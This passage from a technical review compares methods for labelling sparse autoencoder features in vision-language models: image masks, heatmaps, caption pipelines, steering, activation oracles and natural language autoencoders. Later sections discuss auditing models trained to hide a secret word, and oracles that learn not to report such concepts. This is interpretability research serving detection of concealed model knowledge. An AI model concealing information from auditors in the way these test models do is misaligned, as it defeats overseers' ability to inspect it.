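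A broader test was less successful. The researchers gave the model a plain white image, asked what it saw, and raised each of 100 object features in turn. Only 11 changed the answer. On selected examples, GPT-4 rated the relevance of the steered outputs at 6.36 out of 10, against 2.02 for random ones. The labels for the other 89 features may still have been correct, because a feature can track something in a picture without controlling what the model writes. An accurate image label may therefore reveal little about the feature's effect.

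Sometimes the effect was unexpected. A feature active on pictures of chairs made the model write about a chairman, and one active on keys produced a story about developing analytics software. The first case is the reverse of the cloud computing label, because an explainer that saw only pictures could not have discovered the link with the word "chairman". A label based on images alone can also miss part of what a feature does, so the argument for showing the explainer images supports showing it both images and text, as Lanza and colleagues do.

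One of the more useful steering results would also have been hard to predict from a label. LLaVA-NeXT wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether a map showed that Bolivia covers part of the Amazon Basin, although Bolivia wasn't on the map. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model was relying on what it had learned in training, so they looked for features that might make it rely more on text in the image. Increasing the activation of a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs stopped the wrong answer. An auditor searching for features connected with made-up answers would have no reason to examine one labelled "Barcelona".

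### Masks and heatmaps

The explainer can take whole images, masked images or heatmaps as input. With whole images, it has to guess which shared element activates the feature. A mask narrows the options by hiding the inactive patches, but it may leave only fragments, such as a few squares of fur. A heatmap shows the whole image with the active areas coloured, so the explainer can recognise the scene but may name the wrong part of it.

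Ferrando and colleagues compared masks and heatmaps on the same features, from the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and another vision-language model, InternVL3-14B. The explainer again saw the five images that most activated each feature. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they tested the labels on images that the explainer had not seen. They measured IoU and a second score, for which an image generator drew pictures from each label. This score is the probability that one of those pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance.

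| Vision encoder from | IoU, masks | IoU, heatmaps | Generated pictures, masks | Generated pictures, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.723 | 0.791 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.768 | 0.775 |

Labels written from masks matched the active region slightly better, but those written from heatmaps were better for generating images that activate the feature, clearly so for Gemma 3. This is possibly because an explainer that sees the whole scene describes more of it, so the generator draws more of what usually surrounds the feature. That would raise the score whether or not the feature responds to those surroundings. Explainers given heatmaps were also much more likely than those given masks to name a foreground animal when the feature tracks the background.

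Liao and colleagues compromise by extending the visible region by one patch on every side and showing the explainer the original image next to the masked one. They instruct it to describe only the highlighted part. This gives the explainer some context for recognising a fragment, though it may still describe the most noticeable thing in the original.

### When the active patch is not the cause

Masks and heatmaps depend on the active patches showing whatever activates the feature. But by the later layers of a vision encoder, each patch vector contains information from the whole image, so a feature can be active on one patch because of something in another.

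Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, looked for such cases in a CLIP vision encoder. They traced a feature's activity on a patch back through the encoder's layers to estimate how much each part of the original image contributed. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background. The activity came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only when the picture also contained a frowning face. An explainer shown the masked image would see a piece of floor. A heatmap would leave the pills and the face in view but direct attention away from them.

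To check that they had found the real causes, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches from the original one by one, in order of either estimated contribution or activity. They measured how quickly the feature became active again. Ordering by contribution reactivated it faster at every layer they tested. It helped a little even for ordinary features, whose activity is in the expected place.

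They also checked the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Misplaced activity was rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where it affected about 14% of the features. Many of the affected features represented something abstract or composite, such as "three" or "knight in armour". By this estimate, a mask is usually adequate but will fail on some of the features an auditor might find most interesting.

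The problem could be more common inside a language model, where visual tokens pass through many more layers that mix information. This would fit Kravets and colleagues' finding that, in CLIP with Gemma-2-2B, the most active patch was usually not on the named object. Han and colleagues studied only the vision encoder. They also did not give their new maps to an automatic explainer, so it is unclear how much the maps would improve labels. Tracing the causes also takes an extra backward pass through the model, which adds up over hundreds of thousands of features.

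### Comparing images with and without the feature

Even when the explainer looks in the right place, several properties may appear together in all its images. If every picture shows an old man with a white beard, the feature could represent age, beards, white hair or men. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) calls these co-varying attributes and tests whether a better choice of images helps to separate them.

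The experiments used features from vision encoders and three sets of images: computer-generated faces, tissue samples from patients with head and neck cancer, and satellite photographs. The features come from a single vector for the whole image, so there are no active patches to highlight, and the explainer saw whole images. The main explainer was GPT-4.1. To score a label, GPT-4.1 looked at up to 100 new images on which the feature was active and 100 on which it wasn't, and decided which fitted the label. The score is F1, which combines the share of accepted images on which the feature was active with the share of active images that were accepted. Guessing would score about 50%.

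The explainer can rule out some properties if it also sees images on which the feature is inactive. Random inactive images are the simplest option, but a controlled pair should work better because its two images differ only in the feature. To make one, Meissen and colleagues took an image's vector, moved it up and down along the feature's direction, and used an image generator to turn both results into pictures. They also looked for real images close to the version with the feature reduced.

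| Inactive images shown | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Closest real image (better of two methods) | 59.7% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Generated pair | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Generated pairs gave the best labels for faces, where many features are things like glasses or hats that can come off without changing the rest of the face. For tissue and satellite photographs, they did worse than showing no inactive images. It is hard to say what a picture of open water would look like if only the water were different. Even for faces, the advantage depended on the explainer. With Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, random images scored 66.9%, against 64.7% for generated pairs.

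Adding random inactive images helped on all three sets and took almost no extra work. Zhang and colleagues' explainer had no inactive images to compare with.

The number of images and how strongly they activated the feature also affected the score. On faces, going from one example to four raised the score from 48.2% to 57.0%, and 24 examples raised it to 60.9%. Using only the most strongly activating images lowered scores for tissue and satellite photographs by about six points compared with the best setting. In the tissue samples, a feature for pale staining was most active on empty slides, which are pale but show no tissue. Many pipelines use only the top five images, so they could be losing accuracy both by using too few images and by leaving out those that activate the feature less strongly.

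Of the 512 face features, 281 had no label that scored above 75%, from either random images or generated pairs. Inaccurate labels can also score well. In a separate test, Meissen and colleagues built directions for 14 known attributes and checked whether the explainer could name them. Its labels scored 85.2% on average, close to the 88.2% for the correct names, yet it labelled "red lipstick" as "Dark/Black Lipstick" and "dark hair" as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

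They show with a short calculation why a wrong label can score well. Suppose a feature detects its true property with an F1 of $\phi$. Suppose also that a fraction $c$ of the images with that property fit the wrong label, and the same fraction of the images that fit the wrong label have the property. If the two kinds of error are independent, the wrong label's score is roughly:

$$\text{F1}_{\text{wrong label}} \approx c \cdot \phi$$

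If a feature detects dark hair with an F1 of 0.95, and dark hair coincides with a bare head 80% of the time, the incorrect label "bare head" scores 0.76. A correct label for a less precise feature could get the same score. Test images with only one of the two properties, such as dark-haired people wearing hats, would distinguish the incorrect label from the correct one.

### Describing the images first

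The alternative is to have a vision model describe each image and a language model summarise the descriptions. The vision model then only has to recognise what each image shows, and the language model, which may be better at comparison, compares the descriptions. Researchers can also keep a text-only explainer and give it the vision model's descriptions.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, an early method that gives the explainer descriptions of images, and used it to label individual neurons in small image classifiers. A captioning model, BLIP, captioned each of the most activating images, including crops around the active areas. GPT-3.5 then read the captions and suggested five labels. An image generator drew ten pictures for each label, and Bai and colleagues chose between the labels mainly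 by how strongly the pictures activated the neuron.

In a survey with 3,000 ratings, people gave these labels an average of 4.15 out of 5 for one classifier, compared with 3.67 for the best earlier method, and chose them as the best of four about half the time. The earlier methods either chose from a fixed list of words or used a captioning model trained on a small dataset, so the survey doesn't show whether describing images works better than showing them to a capable vision-language model. In a smaller test, the step with generated pictures raised the average rating from 3.84 to 3.97. The step also matters because it tests a text model's label against the neuron's response to pictures.

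Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of images can affect the labels. In a classifier trained on satellite photographs, 42% of the neurons in one layer were labelled "fishing". Switching these neurons off did not change the classifier's accuracy on any type of land. They used ordinary photographs as well as satellite ones to find the labels, so "fishing" may describe how the neurons respond to pictures that the classifier would not normally receive.

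In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) turn the entire image into text. They divide each image into a grid, caption every square, and give a language model the captions for five images, along with the feature's activity on each square on a scale from 0 to 10. The model then writes a label. They score the label with the simulation method of Bills and colleagues, again using captions in place of images, on five other images where the feature is highly active and five random ones.

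Captions of image squares don't depend on the feature, so one set can serve every feature in the dictionary. But the captioner has no information about which details will matter, so it may leave some out. The scorer also reads only the captions, so it can't detect these omissions. Chiaburu and colleagues warn that the size of the squares strongly affects the quality of the explanations. A small square may show only an unrecognisable patch of brown, while a large one may include both a bird and a branch.

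### Liao and colleagues' comparison

Liao and colleagues apply the two-step design to SAE features in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each feature, Qwen3-VL-8B describes the active region in each of ten images. Qwen3-30B, a language model, then reads the ten descriptions and either gives a short phrase or replies "no common characteristic". The same language model describes and summarises the text on which the feature is active. To test the design, Liao and colleagues removed the descriptions and had Qwen3-VL-30B summarise the images and text directly. At layer 5, the two-step pipeline produced a summary for 98.8% of features, compared with 66.4% for the direct method.

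The main example is a feature for Big Ben. Given the masked images, the two-step pipeline produced "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire", while the direct method found no common characteristic. Both methods produced "Big Ben" when given the text.

The 98.8% figure is the share of features that received a summary, correct or not. A model that always replied "objects" would score 100%. A feature also counts if it has only a text summary, so the Big Ben feature is a success for both methods, although the direct method failed on its images.

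Liao and colleagues' other figures separate images from text. Of the features that the two-step pipeline identified at layer 5, 77.2% had both an image summary and a text summary, 17.8% had only an image summary and 5.0% had only a text summary. About 94% of all features therefore had an image summary, compared with at most 66.4% for the direct method, so the two-step pipeline was much more likely to produce a description of the images.

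However, by the same calculation, the two-step pipeline produces a text summary for about 81% of features, again compared with at most 66.4% for the direct method. The direct method must have failed more often on text too, where there are no masked fragments to recognise. Difficulty with masked images, Liao and colleagues' main explanation, therefore can't fully explain the difference. Breaking the task into smaller steps may help with any kind of input, or the language model may have a lower threshold for giving an answer in the two-step pipeline.

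The instructions make the second possibility plausible. They tell the language model to ignore up to two descriptions that don't fit and summarise the majority. One worked example in the prompt has ten descriptions: four mention a human eye or a surprised face, one mentions a giraffe's leg, one mentions dry straw, and four are failed attempts. The example's answer is "human eye with expressive features". A summariser that follows this example will produce a confident label when fewer than half the images support it. If the direct method had stricter instructions, that difference would account for part of the gap.

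The choice of images also makes features look simpler than they are. Liao and colleagues favour images in which the active patches form one coherent region. In their example of a rice feature, they show three images, and the one with the strongest activity is of a shelf with a colour similar to rice. They treat the shelf as noise and rank such images lower. But if the feature responds partly to colour, the shelf is some of the best evidence of that, and the model that writes the descriptions may never see it.

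A fairer comparison would score both sets of labels on new images, including ones that do not activate the feature, as Meissen and colleagues do. It would also use a stronger vision-language model for the direct method. The current result is good evidence that a mid-sized model often fails to summarise masked images in one step, but much weaker evidence that the two-step pipeline's labels are right.

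### What descriptions leave out

Describing the images first works best when the feature responds to something that a vision model would mention. If ten regions show clock towers, most of the descriptions will probably mention a clock or a tower, and a language model can easily find the common element. Descriptions would also have corrected the cloud computing label, since any reasonable description of those pictures would mention clouds.

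The Big Ben feature shows the limits even in a successful case. "Tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" is a fair description, but it doesn't identify the tower. This may be partly because Liao and colleagues instructed the vision model to avoid interpretation and simply state what it sees. Without the name, the descriptions don't give the language model enough information to determine whether the feature responds to Big Ben in particular or to clock towers in general. The text summary suggests Big Ben, but using it would mean relying on a label written from text again. Showing the subject model pictures of other clock towers would reveal whether the feature responds to them too.

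The loss is greater for properties that people rarely put into words, such as a slight blur, a camera angle, a colour cast or the grain of a surface. Suppose all ten images are slightly tilted. The vision model that writes the descriptions processes each image separately, so it will describe a street, a table and a dog without mentioning the tilt. The language model will then either find nothing in common or settle on something irrelevant. An explainer that sees all the images together might detect the tilt.

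Researchers can reduce the information lost in descriptions by asking the vision model for more detail, or for the differences between an active image and an inactive one. They can also write the label from descriptions but score it on real images. If a feature that responds to tilted images is labelled "street scenes", testing the label on new images will turn up upright streets on which the feature is inactive. If the scorer has only descriptions, they may not show which streets were tilted.

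## The case for reading a feature through the model itself

Giving the explainer the right images doesn't solve the problem of properties that appear together, such as old age and white beards. Any set of examples, whether text, images or both, will contain coincidences like this.

A vision-language model turns its internal vectors into words whenever it answers a question about a picture. Researchers can use this ability by putting a feature's direction into the model and asking for a description. The description depends on how the rest of the model processes the direction, not on which examples someone collected.

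A label obtained this way describes the feature's effect, which can differ from what activates the feature. Zhang and colleagues' feature for pictures of chairs made the model write about a chairman, so its label might well be about chairmen.

### A feature added to a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues start with a plain white image. The vision encoder processes it up to a chosen layer, where they add the feature's direction to the vector of every patch. The rest of the encoder and the language model then run on the altered vectors. A prompt tells the model that the image highlights some visual or abstract element, and asks for a one-sentence description of it. In symbols:

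$$e_i \sim m\left(e \mid P,\ \tilde{I},\ h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha\, d_i \ \text{ for every patch } j\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the label for feature $i$, $m$ is the vision-language model, $P$ is the prompt and $\tilde{I}$ is the white image. The vector $h_j$ represents patch $j$ at the chosen layer, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly to add that direction. Ferrando and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by testing on 500 features. Black images and random noise worked about as well as white images.

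The features came from SAEs with 8,192 entries, trained on ImageNet photographs using the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. Each model explained the features of its own encoder, and the Gemma explainer was the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. These features are outside the language model, unlike those in Gemma Scope 2. A vision encoder never processes text, so a text-only explainer would have no examples to work from.

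When Zhang and colleagues tested features with a white image, most had no effect, but those features were in late layers of the language model. Ferrando and colleagues had more success, perhaps because they added the direction in the vision encoder, so the whole language model could process it.

They used four scores. Two come from their comparison of masks and heatmaps: IoU, and the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the feature more than a random photograph does. The others are the CLIP score and the feature's average activity on the generated pictures. The table compares three methods: steering, writing labels from the top five images shown as heatmaps, and a combination in which the model receives the same five images while the feature's direction is added to its encoder.

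| Vision encoder from | Method | IoU | CLIP score | Activity on generated pictures | Probability of beating a random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Steering | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 | Top images | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.364 | 0.791 |
| Gemma 3 | Combined | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.505 | 0.838 |
| InternVL3-14B | Steering | 0.220 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.655 |
| InternVL3-14B | Top images | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.183 | 0.775 |
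| InternVL3-14B | Combined | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.252 | 0.833 |

Steering alone does clearly worse on the generated pictures. Its small lead on IoU disappears when the top images are masked instead of shown as heatmaps, and masked images give better CLIP scores than steering. The combined method is the best overall and takes about as much compute as using the top images alone. Steering does better at a later layer of Gemma's encoder, where it has the highest IoU of any method (0.204) and its probability of beating a random photograph rises to 0.773, compared with 0.908 for the combined method.

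The prompt tells the model to describe something, so a fluent answer is little evidence that the label fits the feature. Ferrando and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure for 1,000 features of the Gemma encoder, replacing each direction with a random one of the same length or with another feature's direction. Average activity on generated pictures fell from 0.353 to 0.008 in both cases, so the labels clearly depend on the feature. IoU fell less, from 0.204 to 0.149 with random directions and 0.138 with other features' directions. A label from the wrong feature therefore gets about two thirds of the right label's IoU, and small differences in the table's IoU column mean little.

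Given the same prompt and the white image with no feature added, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank white space. The 27-billion-parameter version, which wrote the labels, described a stylised bird in flight. If a feature has only a weak effect on the model, its label could be a default answer of this kind. This complicates the choice of model, because label scores otherwise rise from the 4-billion version to the 27-billion one.

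Steering can also be used to check other labels. A feature's top-image label tended to score better when it was similar in meaning to the steering label. An auditor could use disagreement between the two labels to decide which features to examine by hand.

### Branches labelled as birds

The best argument for steering comes from features that respond to backgrounds. Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU between the steering label and the top-image label. For one of them, the explainer given the top images wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the steering label described thin, intertwined branches with small dark berries. They call this error contextual bias. To count such cases, they had Gemma 3 27B sort the labels into backgrounds, animals and everything else. The table shows how many of the 300 features had a background label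 from steering but an animal label from another method.

| Method | Gemma 3, masks | Gemma 3, heatmaps | InternVL3-14B, masks | InternVL3-14B, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 23 | 125 | 19 | 125 |
| Combined | 12 | 116 | 13 | 117 |
| Steering (uses no images) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports 47.7% for the 125 features in Gemma 3, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%, which is the percentage it reports for the same count in InternVL3.

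These numbers don't show how common the error is, because Ferrando and colleagues selected features on which the two methods disagreed most. The zero for steering also seems to follow from the counting method, which starts from features that steering labelled as backgrounds. The table does show that the error is real and that masks prevent most of it without steering.

The combined method has much of the same problem. With heatmaps, it had the best generated-picture scores for both encoders, but it still named an animal for 116 of the selected features in Gemma 3. This mistake may not lower the scores, because a picture of a bird on a branch still contains a branch.

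Steering was also useful for simple visual properties, such as textures and repeating patterns. Earlier research had identified features for depth and perspective as unique to DINOv2, the encoder that trains without captions. Ferrando and colleagues searched the labels of the Gemma encoder and found candidates for both. The steering labels described one as a blurred, out-of-focus background and the other as converging lines that recede into the distance. They call these findings anecdotal, but steering did produce a label for blur, which descriptions of images tend to leave out.

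### Translating visual tokens into words

Other methods translate whole visual tokens, rather than single features, into words. They show what information about a picture the language model can put into words, and researchers could check a feature's label against that information.

LatentLens looks up the stored caption words closest to a visual token and needs no training. Krojer and colleagues report that storing the captions takes about two hours of computing per language model, after which a lookup takes 29 milliseconds per image. One per cent of the captions works nearly as well as all three million. Their results rely on GPT-5 as a judge, and its ratings agreed substantially with human ratings across 1,020 cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

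Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) draw on the model's ability to read in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They placed random English words on photographs, asked four vision-language models to transcribe them, and looked for the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) that fetched the word from the image. When they disabled the 10% of heads that contributed most, the models could no longer transcribe the words.

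The same heads turned out to handle more than writing. When Feucht and colleagues forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers". They then combined the heads into one matrix that can translate any visual token:

$$L = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{O}} W_O^{k}\, W_V^{k}, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(L\,a)\right)$$

The set $\mathcal{O}$ contains the selected heads. For each head $k$, the product $W_O^k W_V^k$ maps the visual token $a$ to what the head would output if it attended only to that token. The model normally uses the matrix $W_U$ to choose its next word, and $p$ is the resulting probability of each word in the vocabulary.

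Feucht and colleagues' method gives sensible words from the first layer, where applying $W_U$ directly to the visual token mostly produces noise. This fits Krojer and colleagues' finding that even early visual tokens are close to text. The method does about as well as LatentLens on most models and 40.5 percentage points better on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, although Krojer and colleagues' later correction probably narrows that gap. It is much better at detecting whether an object is in the picture than at finding where. For Qwen3-VL-8B, its overlap with the object's true outline was 0.190, compared with 0.161 for applying $W_U$ directly.

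The words also correspond to something the model uses. Feucht and colleagues ran the translation backwards to get directions for words, then swapped one word's direction for another's in the visual tokens. After they replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a green plant stem.

In principle, the same matrix could translate a feature's direction, which has the same length as a visual token. Neuronpedia gets its promoted words by translating the direction without the matrix. That might be one reason the words for the feature labelled "images and photos" were so uninformative, and trying the matrix on such features would be an easy way to check.

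### Models trained to describe activations

Researchers have also trained language models specifically to describe activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a model to answer any question about another model's vectors, such as "What is the assistant's tone?". The prompt contains a placeholder for each vector, and after the second layer they add the vector $v_i$ at its placeholder:

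$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at that position. The formula scales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so vectors from different sources enter the oracle at a comparable strength. The input can be an ordinary activation or the difference between two models' activations. It can also be a feature's direction, so an oracle could label features directly. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding feature labelling to the training tasks, but the results were too mixed to justify the added complexity.

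The training data was about a million text examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about passages, and a task of predicting nearby words from an activation. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of the subject model together. One, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The other, the reconstructor $R$, has to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the error:

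$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \left\lVert h - R(z) \right\rVert_2^2$$

The formula doesn't require $z$ to be true or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that came before each activation. A penalty later keeps the verbaliser close to that style. The first stage recovers about 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and the full training recovers 60–80%.

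The results can be useful in an audit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But the texts also contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on general themes, especially those that recur at several positions, and checking them by other means.

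Nobody appears to have published a natural language autoencoder trained or tested on image input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on activations from text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that trained versions exist for four open models. Two of these models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, accept images, but Torrielli and colleagues test them on text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trains improved versions on web text for Qwen3-8B, which does not accept images.

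Like a text-only explainer, these tools therefore have a gap in handling images, though it arises in a different place. The verbaliser first learns to summarise the preceding text, but a visual token may have no text before it. Given a patch from a photograph of a dog, it might describe an article about dogs or produce something unrelated. The Gemma versions are public, so running them on visual tokens would be an easy first test.

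### An oracle trained on images

The method can extend beyond text. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) builds an activation oracle for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. A small network compresses the activations of all the patches into 64 vectors, which replace placeholders in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter language model. The dataset has about 2.5 million questions with answers, based on images generated from 500,000 prompts. For each prompt, a vision-language model wrote two questions about things the prompt specified and three about details it left open.

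The oracle then answered questions about the finished picture using activations from partway through the process. At every step tested, it beat an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model that was given the unfinished image, most clearly at step 6 of 28, when the image is still blurry. Accuracy was low when Yamamoto and colleagues removed the activations or swapped them between questions, so the oracle wasn't just guessing likely answers.

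The oracle for Stable Diffusion could answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint early in image generation, and about colours and textures later. This suggests that a model trained on the right examples can describe visual properties that text alone would leave out. However, Stable Diffusion is an image generator, not a vision-language model, and the oracle describes a whole unfinished image rather than a single feature. The oracle's training answers also came from a vision-language model, so it had little chance to learn about properties that such a model overlooks.

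### Properties that are hard to name

A model can only describe what it has words for. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, looked for directions in visual tokens without translating them into words. They ran 740 photographs through three vision-language models and applied independent component analysis, a method that finds directions whose values vary independently. To interpret each direction, they compared the 100 visual tokens that scored highest on it with object outlines in the photographs and each patch's position and colour.

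Some directions matched objects, such as broccoli or zebras. Others matched patches near the upper left or lower right of the image, whatever those patches showed, and a few matched black regions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of directions tied to position was much higher in the deeper layers. The share stayed lower in Gemma 3 and LLaVA, which may spread information about position over many directions. Kitano and colleagues gave the colour directions as individual examples and did not count them.

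A method that returns single words would have trouble with a direction for the upper left corner. It might return "sky", because photographs often show sky there. Feucht and colleagues' edits show a similar limit. The iPod that replaced the ant had a "glossy, reddish-brown finish", so the direction for "ant" evidently left out the ant's colour and texture.

Models that write whole sentences can express much more, as the steering labels for blur and converging lines show. But steering has trouble with features that encode position. Ferrando and colleagues add the direction to every patch, so a feature for the upper left corner would be active across the whole image, and the model would be unlikely to mention a corner. Adding the direction to one region at a time might help.

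### Oracles that learn not to report a concept

A trained oracle can also fail to mention something it has the words for. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word without stating it, then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. When the copies were trained only on the hinting game, an oracle trained on the "leaf" model became especially bad at finding the word "leaf", although they had expected that it might become especially good at it.

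| Oracle trained on | Exact word found | Word or close meaning found |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A simple classifier could still detect the word in the oracle's own activations, but the oracle didn't include it in its answer. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word. One possible reason is that a concept present in every training example doesn't help the oracle tell one answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore that concept. If so, an oracle trained only on photographs might have trouble reporting what all photographs have in common.

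The table also suggests a remedy, since the oracle trained on the original model did well. Torrielli and colleagues likewise found that natural language autoencoders could name secret words in altered copies of a model without further training. An auditor can therefore train the oracle on the original model and test it on concepts planted in a copy.

### Guessing the input instead of reading the activation

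A verbaliser can score well without explaining anything. If it infers the sentence the subject model was processing and repeats it, the reconstructor can process that sentence and produce nearly the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some verbatim quotation, though it doesn't dominate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

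Torrielli and colleagues have good evidence that these texts do more than repeat the input. They gave the same prompts to three copies of each model, each trained to hide a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The prompts contained none of these words. The verbaliser named the copy's own word at 12–25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the input was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

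Bazzani and Mossing add that Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a book's period or a writer's native language from the verbaliser's texts than from the original document. But longer training made the texts less useful for some tasks, including identifying historical periods, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suspect that repeating the context is one way to improve reconstruction while losing useful information.

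Activation oracles can also guess an answer from the question they are asked and, with a vision-language model, from the question the user asked the model. If a user asks "What breed is this dog?", an oracle that reads the activation at "breed" could mention a dog without using anything from the picture. Reading the visual tokens avoids this in most models, because the image comes before the question and, as Kitano and colleagues point out, later text can't affect earlier tokens. For activations after the image, researchers could test for this by keeping the user's question the same and replacing the dog in the picture with a cat.

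## Whether a feature means the same thing in text and in images

The case for text labels depends on how often a feature responds to the same thing in text and in images. The most direct evidence comes from Liao and colleagues, who had a language model judge whether each feature's image and text summaries match. The table gives the results for a standard SAE at four of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

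| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with at least one summary | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 96.6% |
| Share of these with both summaries | 77.2% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
| Share of these with an image summary only | 17.8% | 18.5% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Share of these with a text summary only | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Features with both summaries where the two agree | 29.4% | 32.7% | 32.2% | 30.8% |

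Most features respond to both images and text in a way that the pipeline can describe, but the two descriptions usually differ.

Take 1,000 features at layer 5. The pipeline would write at least one summary for 988 of them. Of those, 763 would have both summaries, which would agree for 224 features and disagree for 539. Another 176 would have only an image summary, and 49 only a text summary. That makes 939 features with an image summary, and the text summary fits the images for just 224 of them, or 24%. If $b$ is the share of features with both summaries, $v$ the share with an image summary only and $a$ the rate of agreement, the calculation is:

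$$\frac{b\,a}{b+v} = \frac{0.772 \times 0.294}{0.772 + 0.178} \approx 0.24$$

The same formula gives 26% at layer 10, 23% at layer 15 and 22% at layer 20.

### How far to trust the 24%

Qwen3-30B scores how well each pair of summaries agrees, from 0 to 1. Its instructions call for 1.0 for a match or a clear instance, such as a dog breed and "dog", about 0.7 for a part and its whole, about 0.5 for two types of the same thing, such as "chihuahua" and "malamute", and 0 for animals and plants. Liao and colleagues count every score above 0 as agreement, which is a low standard. A text label of "chihuahua" would count as agreeing with a feature that responds to pictures of malamutes. A stricter standard could only lower the 24%.

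Mistakes in the summaries have the opposite effect, because if the vision model misdescribes the image regions, the summaries can disagree even when the feature means the same thing in both. Human reviewers rejected about one in four of Zhang and colleagues' image labels. Suppose a quarter of the image summaries here were also wrong, all the text summaries were correct, and wrong summaries never matched by luck. The 224 agreements would then come from about 299 features with a consistent meaning, raising the share from 24% to 32%. Errors at that rate would explain only a small part of the disagreement.

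The result is harder to interpret because the texts are one-sentence captions that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote for the same collection of images. Captions mostly name visible things, so they should agree with images more often than web text or chats do. But they cover few subjects. If a feature's usual subject in text never comes up in them, the captions that activate it most may share only an accidental word, and the text summary will be misleading. Liao and colleagues also don't report how often the judge accepts summaries from two unrelated features as matching, so some of the agreement could be due to chance.

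The SAE learned from images and captions together. With a text-trained SAE, like those in Gemma Scope 2, the share of fitting labels could be higher because fewer features would be purely visual. It could also be lower if features learned from text respond to visual properties that don't match their meaning in text.

A figure near 24% is compatible with the more encouraging results of Venhoff and colleagues and Kravets and colleagues, who checked whether any of the three most active features had a label that matched the picture. If each label had an independent 24% chance of fitting, at least one of the three would fit 56% of the time ($1 - 0.76^3$).

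### Errors to expect from a text-only explainer

A text-only explainer has nothing to describe for some features, such as the 176 features at layer 5 that have only an image summary. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) mentions features that respond to badly cropped images. Captions seldom mention cropping, so even a very large sample of them might not reveal what these features do.

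A label can also be correct for text but omit what the feature responds to in images. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, a feature responds to descriptions of Pomeranian dogs, their fluffy coats and their bright eyes. The text summary, "pomeranian dog", is right, but it does not cover the images that activate the feature, which are summarised as "urban skyline with text elements".

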